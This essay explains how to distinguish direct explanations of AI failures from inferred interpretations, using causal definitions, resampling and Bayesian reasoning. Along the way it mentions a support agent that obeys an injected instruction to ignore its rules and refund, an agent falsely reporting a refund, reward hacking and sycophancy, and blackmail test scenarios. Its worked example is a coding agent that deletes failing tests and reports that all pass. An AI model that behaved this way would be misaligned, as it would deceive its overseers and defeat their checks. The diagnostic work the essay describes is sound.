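# Explanation and Interpretation: Two Ways of Saying Why an AI System Failed

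## Two ways to answer why something failed

Explanation and interpretation are two ways of answering why something happened. Suppose a friend arrives an hour late for dinner and says that the railway cancelled her train. Now suppose instead that she says nothing, and her host notices her wet coat and a bicycle helmet. He works out that she probably came by bicycle and that the rain slowed her down. Both answers give a cause for her lateness, but the friend was there when it happened, while the host has put together a story that would account for the coat and helmet.

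Her answer is an explanation, a claim that a particular event happened because of a specific cause, based on a direct account of that cause. A direct account can be a record of the process, such as a log, the result of a test that changes the cause, or the testimony of someone in a position to know, such as a traveller. His answer is an interpretation, a claim about what plausibly caused the event, which he reached without a direct account because it would fit the evidence. The rain is only a candidate cause, one of the possible causes that would fit what the host can see. A puncture or a late start from work would fit too.

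Machine learning researchers use both words in other ways. Many call a model "interpretable" when people can understand its inner workings, and some call any account of a model's output an "explanation", even if no one has checked it.

Whether an answer is an explanation or an interpretation depends on how the speaker knows it, not on the wording. "She's late because the railway cancelled her train" is an explanation when the friend says it, and still is when the host repeats it to the table. Another guest, who knows only that the line has been bad all week, might say the same sentence, but his is an interpretation, however sure he sounds. "Probably" and "must have" can signal an interpretation, but people drop them.

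Courts draw a similar line between kinds of evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *1.12 Direct and Circumstantial Evidence*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, defines direct evidence as what a witness personally saw, heard or did, and circumstantial evidence as any fact from which jurors could find another fact. In its example, a wet sidewalk in the morning suggests that it rained overnight, but a garden hose left on could also explain the water. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 223. Direct and Circumstantial Evidence* (2025) contrasts a witness who saw the rain with one who saw somebody come indoors in a wet raincoat.

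The match is not exact, because courts classify evidence for facts of every kind, while the question here is about causes. A witness who watched the rain fall gives direct evidence of rain, but not of why the friend was late. Similarly, the railway's log can prove that the 6.10 did not run, but we need the friend's word or her ticket to connect her with that train.

Neither instruction ranks direct evidence above circumstantial evidence, with good reason, since a direct account can be false. The friend may have overslept and be lying to hide it, or she may be mistaken because the train left from another platform while she waited. In either case her explanation would be false, and the host's guess from the coat could be right. The helmet is slight evidence against her account, since people who have been waiting for a train don't usually arrive carrying one.

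### Naming a cause and backing it

Two things can vary separately in an answer of this kind: whether it names a specific cause, and what backs it.

| | Backing: a direct account | Backing: fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specific cause named | The friend: "The railway cancelled my train." | The host, looking at the coat: "The rain slowed her down." |
| No specific cause named | The friend: "Something came up on the way." | The host, looking at the clock: "Something must have held her up." |

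The friend's remark that something came up explains very little, but it is easy to mistake for an explanation because the friend is the right person to give one. The host's remark about the rain can be mistaken for knowledge because it is specific.

Companies give "something came up" answers about their software. In April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, told a developer that each subscription now covered only one device. No such policy existed. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the company's co-founder Michael Truell confirmed the error and called it "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He was well placed to know, and his statement attributes the mistake to the bot rather than to, say, an unannounced policy change. But he did not say why the bot produced that sentence. The vaguest answer in the table also has a counterpart, "the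 AI is just weird", which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wants people to move beyond.

### A chatbot gets a refund wrong

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for flights on Air Canada's website after his grandmother died, and the site's chatbot suggested that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. Airline employees later told him that he could not. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars (Rivers, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). PYMNTS interprets the ruling to mean that the airline was liable whatever had produced the chatbot's statement. The same article describes a general type of error in which a system that lacks an answer makes up one that sounds right. Saying that Moffatt's chatbot did this would be an interpretation, and an outdated help page among its sources would explain the wrong answer about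 equally well.

Suppose a shop has a chatbot that can issue refunds itself. A customer sends back a £20 shirt from a £60 order, and the chatbot refunds her £60. An engineer checks the log and finds that the shop's database returned 60 when the chatbot looked up the price of the shirt. She corrects the entry and reruns the conversation several times, and the chatbot refunds £20 each time. She can now explain the error. Her colleague, who has only the conversation, sees that the customer wrote "I sent it back" and suggests that the chatbot took "it" to mean the whole order. He is interpreting, and he can hardly do more with that evidence.

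How much we can explain from a log depends on the question. For *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) built 555 customer-service and other business tasks for AI agents, systems that use software tools as well as talk. They recorded the dialogue, every tool call and the final state of the database. One failure that worries them is an agent telling a customer it has issued a refund without ever calling the refund tool. In one of their runs, an agent processed the same $15.50 checkout twice. The run passed the checks on the agent's reply, its actions and their order. Only the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 instead of 155, revealed the mistake. For four systems they compared, judging by the reply alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

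With a record like this, we can explain that a customer has no money because the chatbot never sent the request. To say why the chatbot never sent it, we also need some knowledge of how these systems work.

### What happens inside the chatbot

The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units that pass numbers forward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the model's weights as the strengths of those connections. Training sets the weights. In the first stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make wrong predictions less likely. In CSET's example, if a model confidently continues "to be or not to" with "the", the algorithm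 makes "the" less likely and "be" more likely.

Developers then usually add reinforcement learning. They score the model's outputs, or have a program score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more common. The score is called the reward, but the name does not imply that the model wants it.

The weights normally stay fixed while customers use the chatbot. The prompt, or input, differs from one customer to the next, and this changes the activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes the prompt. The prompt often contains more than the customer typed, because a company can place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. Many models also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, but this text can leave out what actually produced the answer. A transcript is the saved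 text of the whole exchange, including tool calls if the system keeps them, but it ordinarily doesn't include the activations.

For each position in the text, the model computes a probability for every possible token. As the last step, the surrounding software usually draws one at random, picking likelier tokens more often. This is called sampling, and because of it the same prompt can lead to a correct refund on Monday and a wrong one on Tuesday. Banerjee and colleagues ran their benchmark three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the sixteen systems, passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 30 individual tasks switched between pass and fail.

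Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task. They run the task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, and score consistency as (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that gets the same refund right on three tries out of five scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. When someone asks why a single refund went wrong, a low score means the same prompt may well produce a correct refund next time, even if nobody has fixed anything.

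A model's output can vary even without random sampling. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which the software always took the most probable token. The testers gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times and got 80 different texts. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

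A popular answer among engineers was that computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition slightly changes the total, and processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order. This interpretation was reasonable and partly right, since rounding does matter. But Thinking Machines traced the changing order to batch size instead. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Once the testers rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all thousand texts came out the same. The popular answer had no direct account like this to support it.

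### Where a cause can lie

CSET lists five places to look when a language model misbehaves: the training data, the training goal, the network's design, the software around the model, and the context of the conversation. The network's design is the same for a good refund and a bad one, so the other four are usually more useful when investigating a single failure.

A model can learn a shortcut from its training data. In CSET's example, a medical model learned to predict disease from the hospital's watermark on a chest X-ray instead of the patient's anatomy. A shop's chatbot might similarly reproduce other shops' refund rules because its training text is full of them. A failure can also come from the training goal, which is whatever the scoring treated as good. In April 2025, a change to the later stages of training made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter and agree with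 users, and OpenAI withdrew the update. A chatbot scored on how pleased its customers are may give generous refunds.

The faulty database entry in the invented case is part of the surrounding software. According to CSET, the surrounding software also explains why the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refused to criticise China's ruling party. The refusals disappeared when people downloaded the weights and ran the model themselves, which suggested that they came from a filter around the model. Context covers the system prompt and everything said so far, including an ambiguous "it". One misleading message can affect replies many turns later.

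More than one of these can contribute to the same failure. The database returned the wrong price for the shirt, but a model with different training might have flagged a £60 shirt in a £60 order of several items. The engineer's test shows that correcting the entry was enough to prevent the error, but not that it was the only way to do so.

People often say of a failed model that "it failed because training rewarded it", and the sentence can be an explanation or an interpretation. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contains both. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality with a separate reward. Staff compared outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words, and in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, this reward tended to score the outputs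 with creature words higher. For Nerdy conversations, then, "training rewarded it" is based on the scores, which are a record of the training process. Repeating the training without that reward would provide stronger evidence.

Goblins also appeared for users who had never chosen the Nerdy personality, even though the reward did not apply without it. During training, mentions had risen in nearly the same proportion with and without the personality, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. It introduced this conclusion with "the evidence suggests", which is the right wording for an interpretation, even a fairly strong one like this.

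The claim is much weaker when the only evidence is behaviour that a reward would explain. Researchers at OpenAI, writing on the company's alignment blog, consider a model they trained to represent its grader, the program that scores its work, as preferring one way of writing a loop. If the model starts writing loops that way, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, but it would write the same code if it had inferred that the user prefers such loops, or if the training had made them more prominent. So the researchers make the grader's supposed preference conflict with that of another authority, such as the user, and check which preference the code matches.

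## Explaining a single failure by its cause

One way to find out which of two possible causes is at work is to make them conflict. Often a simpler way is an intervention, which means changing one factor while holding the rest fixed to see whether the outcome changes. Suppose a car will not start, a mechanic swaps the battery, and the car starts. When he says that the battery was flat, he is giving an explanation, because he changed the suspected cause and the outcome changed with it.

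Holding the rest fixed is harder than it looks. To fit the new battery, the mechanic also had to loosen and retighten the cables, and a loose cable can also keep a car from starting. To check, he can put the old battery back and tighten the cables properly. If the car is dead again, the cables were not the cause.

His answer also depends on what the owner wants to know. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) drew on more than 250 social science publications and concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. The flat battery explains why the car failed today when it started yesterday. But if the owner asks why her car failed when an identical one parked beside it on the same cold night did not, she also needs to hear that she left the headlights on.

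In the case of the £20 shirt, the wrong price in the shop's database likewise explains why the customer got a refund of £60 rather than £20, but not why she got money rather than store credit. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) treats a cause as relevant if it makes a difference to the contrast in the question.

The battery swap relies on what lawyers call the but-for test, under which A is a cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. The test applies to one event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates claims about a single event, such as that faulty brakes caused a particular accident, from general claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Cold weather drains car batteries, but it may have had nothing to do with this one. A mouse may have chewed through a cable, even though mice cause very few breakdowns.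 Mechanics can use general claims to decide where to look first. Miller found that a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy people as an explanation unless it comes with a cause. "Chatbots often misread pronouns" may be true, but it doesn't show that this chatbot misread this customer's "it".

### When the but-for test fails

Suppose a car's battery is flat and its starter motor has burnt out. Either fault alone would keep the car from starting. If a mechanic replaces only the battery, the car still won't start, so by the but-for test the flat battery is not a cause. The same reasoning rules out the starter motor, so by this test the failure has no cause.

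The test also fails when one fault causes a failure that another would otherwise have caused. In an example that Halpern takes from the philosophical literature, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, yet everyone agrees that her throw broke it.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a repair in 2001, which Halpern simplified in 2015. They describe a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how some depend on others. In the 2015 version, a fact X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

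1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if they keep the values they actually had and X changes, the outcome does not happen.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

When no other variables are held fixed, condition 2 is the but-for test. It repairs that test by letting the investigator hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they actually took.

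A refund can have the same structure as the broken bottle. A customer asks for her money back after the return period has ended. The chatbot relies on an outdated policy page and approves the request. Had it refused, the request would have gone to an overnight script that approves everything because of a bug. So the chatbot approves if the page is outdated, the script approves if it has the bug and the chatbot did not approve, and the refund goes out if either approves.

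| | Chatbot approves | Script approves | Refund goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Yes |
| Page corrected | No | Yes | Yes |
| Page corrected, script frozen at "no" | No | No | No |
| Bug fixed | Yes | No | Yes |

Correcting the page alone would not prevent the refund, because the script would then approve it. But the script did not actually approve anything, so the investigator may freeze it in that state. With the page corrected and the script frozen, no refund goes out, so the outdated page is a cause. The bug is not a cause, because the chatbot would still approve the refund if the bug were fixed, even with other variables frozen at their actual values.

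The calculation depends on the two middle columns. In a model containing only the page, the bug and the refund, the two faults would be interchangeable, just as Suzy and Billy would be if nobody knew whose rock hit the bottle. So the investigator needs a record of what happened in between, such as a log showing that the chatbot approved the request and the script never ran.

For the car with two faults, the 2015 definition counts the pair of faults as the cause and each fault as only part of it. The 2001 version counts each fault as a cause by itself, because it allows the investigator to imagine the other fault away. Halpern sees merit in both results. The 2015 definition at least distinguishes this car from one that fails only when both faults are present, where fixing either fault would prevent the failure.

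Halpern knows of no way to prove that a definition of cause is the right one, and some cases remain awkward. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has changed their mind and left out the poison. The drinker survives. Most people would say the antidote played no part in this, but under the 2015 definition the antidote and the assassin's restraint together are a cause. Halpern handles this by considering only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened, which rules out a world with poison and no antidote. This fits most people's judgement, but the answer then depends on what the investigator regards as normal.

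### Why people name one cause

Even a simple breakdown has many causes that pass the but-for test. The battery went flat because the owner left the headlights on, the battery was six years old, and the car has no automatic cut-off for its lights. According to Miller, people almost never expect the complete list. They pick one or two causes, and he reviews several influences on their choice, including how abnormal a cause was, when it occurred, and whether anyone could control it.

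The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation helps make sense of the last of these. As Yao summarises it, X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or the probability of Y. Causes are things one could in principle change to get a different result. The mechanic names the battery because he can replace it, the owner names the headlights because she can remember to switch them off, and a car designer might name the missing cut-off, though they don't disagree about what happened. Woodward also prefers causes that have the same effect when background conditions change. A flat battery will stop this car in any weather, whereas leaving the lights on for an hour may matter only on a cold night with an old battery.

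Abnormality can be measured. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, describe a failure that needs four events in a row. The first happens one time in a thousand. The second always follows the first, the third follows the second one time in a thousand, and the fourth follows the third one time in a hundred. The whole sequence therefore has a probability of one in 10⁸. The first and third events each contribute three of those eight powers of ten, the fourth contributes two, and the second contributes none. An explanation that names only the first and third events scores 6/8, or 0.75. The second event is as necessary as the others, but a good short explanation can leave it out because it was certain to follow the first. The paper also shows that the first event in a chain can be a weak explanation of the last even when each event strongly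 explains the next, so an incident report can sound convincing at every step and still trace the failure back to an event that explains little of it.

### Failures that happen only some of the time

A single rerun proves little about a chatbot's failure because the chatbot's output varies by chance, whereas a flat battery stops a car every time the owner turns the key. If an engineer deletes a suspicious instruction and the next refund is correct, it might have been correct anyway. Woodward's definition allows for this, since it counts a change in probability as an effect. Engineers measure such a change by resampling, which means running the model repeatedly from a chosen point, often with one thing edited, and counting how often it does the same thing.

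Suppose a support bot has wrongly approved a refund, and an engineer suspects that the cause is a line in its system prompt telling it to keep customers happy no matter what. She replays the request 100 times with the line and 100 times without it. The bot approves the refund 40 times with the line and 4 times without it.

The line clearly makes wrong refunds more common, but it may not have been necessary for the one that happened. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity as the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both occurred. The engineer can't observe this directly, because no run both includes the line and leaves it out, but she can calculate bounds on it.

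Each replay can be treated as having its own set of random draws, and the same set could be used with and without the line. Of every 100 sets, 40 produce a wrong refund with the line and 4 produce one without it. Let *a* be the number of those 100 that produce a wrong refund both with and without the line.

| | Wrong without the line | Right without the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong with the line | *a* | 40 − *a* | 40 |
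| Right with the line | 4 − *a* | 56 + *a* | 60 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The original failure belongs somewhere in the top row. The line was necessary in 40 − *a* of those 40 cases, and *a* cannot be more than 4. So the probability of necessity is at least

(0.40 − 0.04) / 0.40 = 0.9.

It could be as high as 1, if *a* is 0. It is exactly 0.9 if the line never prevents a wrong refund, because the 4 − *a* cell is then empty. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity.

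The lower limit equals 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the ratio of the two failure rates, here 10. Courts have often held a defendant responsible for an illness when exposure to the defendant's product more than doubled the risk. Tian and Pearl point out that doubling the risk puts the probability of necessity at 0.5 or more, provided that the exposed people don't otherwise differ from the rest. The courts' rule is therefore a cautious way to apply the "more probable than not" standard.

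The line was not sufficient to cause the failure, since 60 of the 100 replays with it went right. By similar reasoning, if a run goes right without the line, the probability that it would have gone wrong with the line is only about 0.38 to 0.42. Something else also has to go wrong, even if it is only chance.

One assumption behind the figure of 0.9 is that the replays with and without the line don't differ in any other way that matters. If the engineer had compared shops that use the line with shops that don't, their customers might have differed too. She avoided this problem by choosing which replays got the line. But deleting a line also shortens the prompt. One control that Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) propose in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* is a placebo, a harmless text of the same length that replaces the suspect one.

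The original failure must also have occurred under the same conditions as the replays, with the same model, prompt and data. The counts give only estimates of the failure rates. With 100 replays each, the 95% intervals run from about 31% to 50% with the line and from about 2% to 10% without it. Using the less favourable end of each interval reduces the lower limit to about 0.68. More replays would narrow the intervals.

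But more replays cannot close the gap between 0.9 and 1. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that extra knowledge of the causal structure can narrow such gaps. The gap is also narrow when the failure rarely happens without the suspected cause, as Haghighat and Janzing note for rare events in general. If the bot had approved only 4 wrong refunds in 10,000 replays without the line, the lower limit would be 0.999.

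### Fixing the random draws

The calculation gives a probability for a typical failure with the line. To learn about a particular failure, the engineer would like to keep its random draws and delete only the line. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) introduced a way to do this for medical decisions, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models.

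To choose the next token, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with the probability the model gives it. The added numbers are the only source of chance, so the engineer can save them, delete the line, recompute the scores and add the same numbers again. If nobody saved them, Ravfogel and colleagues' method generates sets of numbers that would have produced the observed text. Many different sets would have produced it, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out, so the answer is again a probability.

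Reusing the random numbers a model drew when generating a text separates the effects of an edit from the effects of chance. Ravfogel and colleagues altered the language model GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated sentences about the museum with the same random numbers. In one sentence, the city changed as intended, but the founding date also changed from 1308 to 1108, and the founder became a pope. With new random numbers, such differences could have been due to chance.

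But the answer for a single failure depends on how the software uses its random draws. In one possible design, the bot's software draws a number between 0 and 1 and approves the refund if the number is below 0.40 with the line or below 0.04 without it. Every draw that leads to approval without the line also does so with it, so the line was necessary in exactly 36 of 40 failures. A second design differs only in that, without the line, the software approves when the number is above 0.96. No draw then leads to approval both ways, so the line was necessary in all 40 failures. Counting approvals cannot distinguish the designs, because both approve 40 refunds in 100 with the line and 4 in 100 without it. Oberst and Sontag make the same point with a four-outcome example and conclude that the choice between such designs cannot be tested with data.

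One defense of the Gumbel method is that it has a property called counterfactual stability: the outcome can switch from one option to another only if the other option has become more likely relative to the first. Deleting the line makes refusal more likely relative to approval, so it can never turn a refusal into an approval. This is monotonicity, which gives exactly 0.9 for a single choice between approving and refusing.

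Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects this reasoning as a general account. He argues that a language model is meant to be a random process, and that the details of its sampling software are not part of the model. On this view, the engineer should find out what the bot would have done without the line by removing it and running the bot again. The bot then refuses with a probability of 0.96, and nothing more can be said about the particular failure. Beckers accepts that preferring counterfactuals close to the original output is useful for some purposes, but this preference makes it harder to find the changes that would have led to a different output.

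His objection is right about most deployed systems, where the engineer doesn't control the sampler. If the software sampled this way and kept its random numbers, rerunning it with those numbers is a fair test of what it would have done. Otherwise, the Gumbel method adds an assumption about the software. This hardly matters in the refund case, because 0.9 and 0.96 support the same conclusion. If there had been 40 wrong refunds with the line and 30 without it, the Gumbel method would give 0.25 and Beckers's approach 0.70. The counts would be consistent with anything from 0.25 to 1, and an engineer could report that range without choosing between the two methods.

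A counterfactual also depends on the model of the world used to compute it. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and learned a treatment policy from data that left out their glucose levels. Their method picked out patients who had died but, by its estimate, would probably have lived under the new policy. For one such patient, the full record showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

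### Finding the step that mattered

An AI agent often takes many steps before it fails, and the failure may appear at a later step than the one that determined it, as *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call moved the money, but it only carried out the decision made in the previous step.

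Shah's software looks for that decision by resampling. It keeps the steps before a chosen point as they were, lets the agent choose again from there, and counts how often the run still ends badly. Rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it, so looking up the order may seem to matter only because the agent then gets another chance to make the real decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a detectable difference in how the run ends.

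Sometimes a run fails only when two steps both go wrong. Shah tested this with a toy process in which each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time and the run fails only if both do. Rerunning both steps of a failed run leaves a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of failure, so together they lower it by 0.91. Measuring each step separately gives effects that add up to more than that. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over cases where the other step stays as it was and cases where it is rerun. This gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45. Shah's tests used artificial processes with known answers, and Shah reports no comparable check on real agents.

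The main alternative is to have a language model read the transcript and name the faulty step. On the Who&When benchmark for this task, the best method at its release in 2025 found the right step only about 14% of the time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that a finished transcript doesn't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it, which would be a problem even for a better model. *CausalFlow* (2026) instead changes individual steps and reruns what follows. On four benchmarks, this turned a substantial share of failed runs into successes. A successful change shows that the run could still be saved at that step, though the original mistake may have come earlier.

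The problem of Suzy and Billy also arises when researchers resample a model's reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) generated 100 continuations for each sentence in a model's chain of thought, and found that models often restate an idea after it is removed. If the idea returns two sentences later, the final answer may stay the same even though the idea matters a great deal. The researchers therefore resample until the idea no longer returns, then measure the effect of removing it. A replacement sentence may also mean much the same as the original, so *Thought Anchors* (2025) counts only replacements with a different meaning.

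Macar and colleagues also compared two ways of inserting a new thought, such as a doubt, into the reasoning. The test scenarios gave a model the chance to blackmail someone or expose private information. Sentences that the researchers wrote themselves, or took from other transcripts, had little effect on what the model did. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point, with the intended meaning, had much larger effects, and for some kinds of thought they eliminated the behaviour. So when a handwritten edit changes nothing, the model may have ignored the sentence because it was out of place, and the engineer can't yet rule out that the idea it expressed affects the behaviour.

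### Where the car analogy breaks down

A mechanic has only one car to test and can't return to the cold morning when it failed. An engineer can copy a model and rerun it thousands of times, which lets her measure how necessary a cause was to the failure. But she has to check that her copy is in the same state as the original, whereas the mechanic knows he is working on the car that broke down.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They used fixed rules instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the restored environment. They saved 24 states during live runs, restored them from identical snapshots, and gave the restored copies the same random seed. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20%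 of the time.

The snapshots had left out the live run's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the copies drew different numbers from the live run. When the researchers saved and restored the position as well, all 24 copies matched the live run. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the error, as would checking only the final score, which was the same every time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history to report a measured comparison with the original run. That may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers, where even the number of other users can affect the output.

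Editing the transcript doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If a bot misreads an order and changes the customer's record, deleting the misreading from the conversation leaves the record wrong. The rerun measures only the effect of what the bot reads, with the damage to the record still in place. To measure the whole effect, the engineer must restart from before the mistake or repair the record too. The difference can be large. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each started from a correct version of the software, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work.

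*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* describes a method that changes one of a chatbot's replies and then replays the user's later messages unchanged. This holds the user fixed, as an intervention should, but a real customer might have responded differently to the new reply.

Sometimes an investigator can't rerun the system because the provider has withdrawn the model or nobody saved the prompt. The investigator then has to work from whatever evidence of the failure remains.

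## Inferring a likely cause from evidence

Suppose a woman comes down in the morning to a wet kitchen floor, and nobody saw what happened. The dishwasher may have leaked overnight, someone may have dropped a glass of water, or rain may have blown in through the window. She notices that the puddle starts under the dishwasher door and smells of detergent, and that the windowsill is dry. She concludes that the dishwasher probably leaked.

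The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) called the first step in this kind of reasoning abduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, someone observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be expected if some hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Peirce was right to ask only for suspicion, because a dropped glass would explain a wet floor as well as a leak would. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that abduction can't produce new ideas, since the reasoner must already have the hypothesis in mind. He considered using it to select hypotheses worth testing, but thought it would let too many through.

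In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman proposed a stronger rule, which he called inference to the best explanation. Under this rule, people may infer that a hypothesis is true if it would explain the evidence better than any rival and they can first reject the rivals (Dellsén, 2024, *Abductive Reasoning in Science*). Peter Lipton later divided the reasoning into two stages, drawing up a shortlist of hypotheses and choosing from it. *Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000) adds that the best hypothesis must also be "sufficiently good", since scientists sometimes accept none of the hypotheses they have.

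These philosophers call any hypothesis an explanation if it would account for the evidence, whether or not anyone has a direct account of the cause. In a case like the kitchen floor, their "best explanation" is the best candidate cause, and the woman who infers it has an interpretation. She gets there in five steps:

1. She notices a fact that needs a cause. The floor is wet, and last night it was dry.
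2. She lists candidate causes, each of which would make the wet floor unsurprising.
3. She works out what else each candidate would lead her to expect. A leak would leave detergent in the water, and rain would wet the sill.
4. She compares those expectations with what she finds, and drops or demotes the candidates that fit badly.
5. She accepts the best remaining candidate if it is good enough and clearly better than the next one. Otherwise she leaves the matter open and keeps looking.

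Comparing a case with a similar one that turned out differently makes it much easier to judge which possible causes are less likely. Lipton's example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who investigated why many women in a nineteenth-century hospital were dying of childbed fever after giving birth. Almost all the cases came from one of the two maternity wards. An epidemic in the surrounding districts would have struck both wards, so it could not explain the difference. But medical students went straight from autopsies to examine women in the ward with almost all the cases, and did not examine those in the other. Semmelweis inferred that the students were carrying the infection.

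### The same reasoning with numbers

Bayes' rule turns this comparison into arithmetic. For each candidate cause H, the investigator needs two numbers. The prior, P(H), is how probable H was before she looked at the evidence E. The likelihood, P(E | H), is how probable that evidence would be if H were true. The rule combines them into the posterior, which is how probable H is in the light of the evidence:

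P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If the candidates exclude one another and cover every possibility, P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all of them.

An investigator can sometimes judge which cause is likelier without numerical probabilities. Dellsén repeats an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha in which a doctor examines an injured child and wonders whether the child has pulled a muscle or torn a ligament. Children of that age often tear ligaments and rarely pull muscles, so the prior favours the ligament. The symptoms are also just what a torn ligament would produce, so the likelihood favours it too. When the prior and the likelihood favour different causes, the investigator has to weigh one against the other.

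Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software, to "clean up the tests and get everything working". Tests are short programs that check whether the software does what it should. Later the developer finds that the agent has deleted several test files, and nobody kept a log of its work. She considers three candidate causes:

- The agent misread the instruction and took "clean up" as permission to remove old files. Such misreadings are common, so she gives this a prior of 0.6.
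- Training left the agent with a habit of making tests pass by any means. She gives this 0.1. "Habit" here means only a tendency to behave in a certain way, and implies nothing about motives.
- A tool error made the agent delete files it was trying to move or rename. She gives this 0.3.

Then she notices that every deleted file contained a failing test. A habit of making tests pass would very probably produce that pattern, since deleting a failing test removes the failure from the report. Someone clearing out old files would usually have deleted some passing tests too. A faulty tool would almost never delete only files with failing tests, unless it had somehow been given the list of failures.

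| Candidate cause | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.39 |
| Learned habit | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.52 |
| Tool error | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.155 | 1 (before rounding) |

The learned habit was the least likely of the candidate causes before the evidence, and it is now the most likely. But a developer who reported "the agent deleted the tests because training taught it to cheat" would still have a 48% chance of being wrong.

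The ranking is also sensitive to her priors. If she had started with 0.05 for the habit and 0.65 for the misreading, the misreading would have been more probable than the habit, at 0.54 to 0.33. She might base her priors on the company's earlier incidents, if it has counted them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) notes that mainstream Bayesians accept any priors that obey the laws of probability, so two careful developers could disagree about the cause without either making an arithmetic error.

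It can also be hard to decide which hypotheses are rivals. Harman observes in *Competition for Evidential Support* that competing hypotheses need not contradict each other, and that the principles for telling when they compete are obscure. Here, training could have made the agent more inclined to read "clean up" as "delete whatever fails", and then two of the listed causes would have operated together. The developer can avoid this problem by defining the boundaries between causes herself. For example, she might count a case as learned habit only if the agent would have deleted the tests even under a clear instruction.

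### Looking for evidence that separates the candidates

Suppose the agent's final message was "All tests now pass." With the failing tests gone, the agent would probably have written this whatever the cause of the deletion. So the message fits the habit perfectly but is little or no evidence for it over the other two candidates. If the likelihood of the message is 0.9 under all three, their posteriors don't change.

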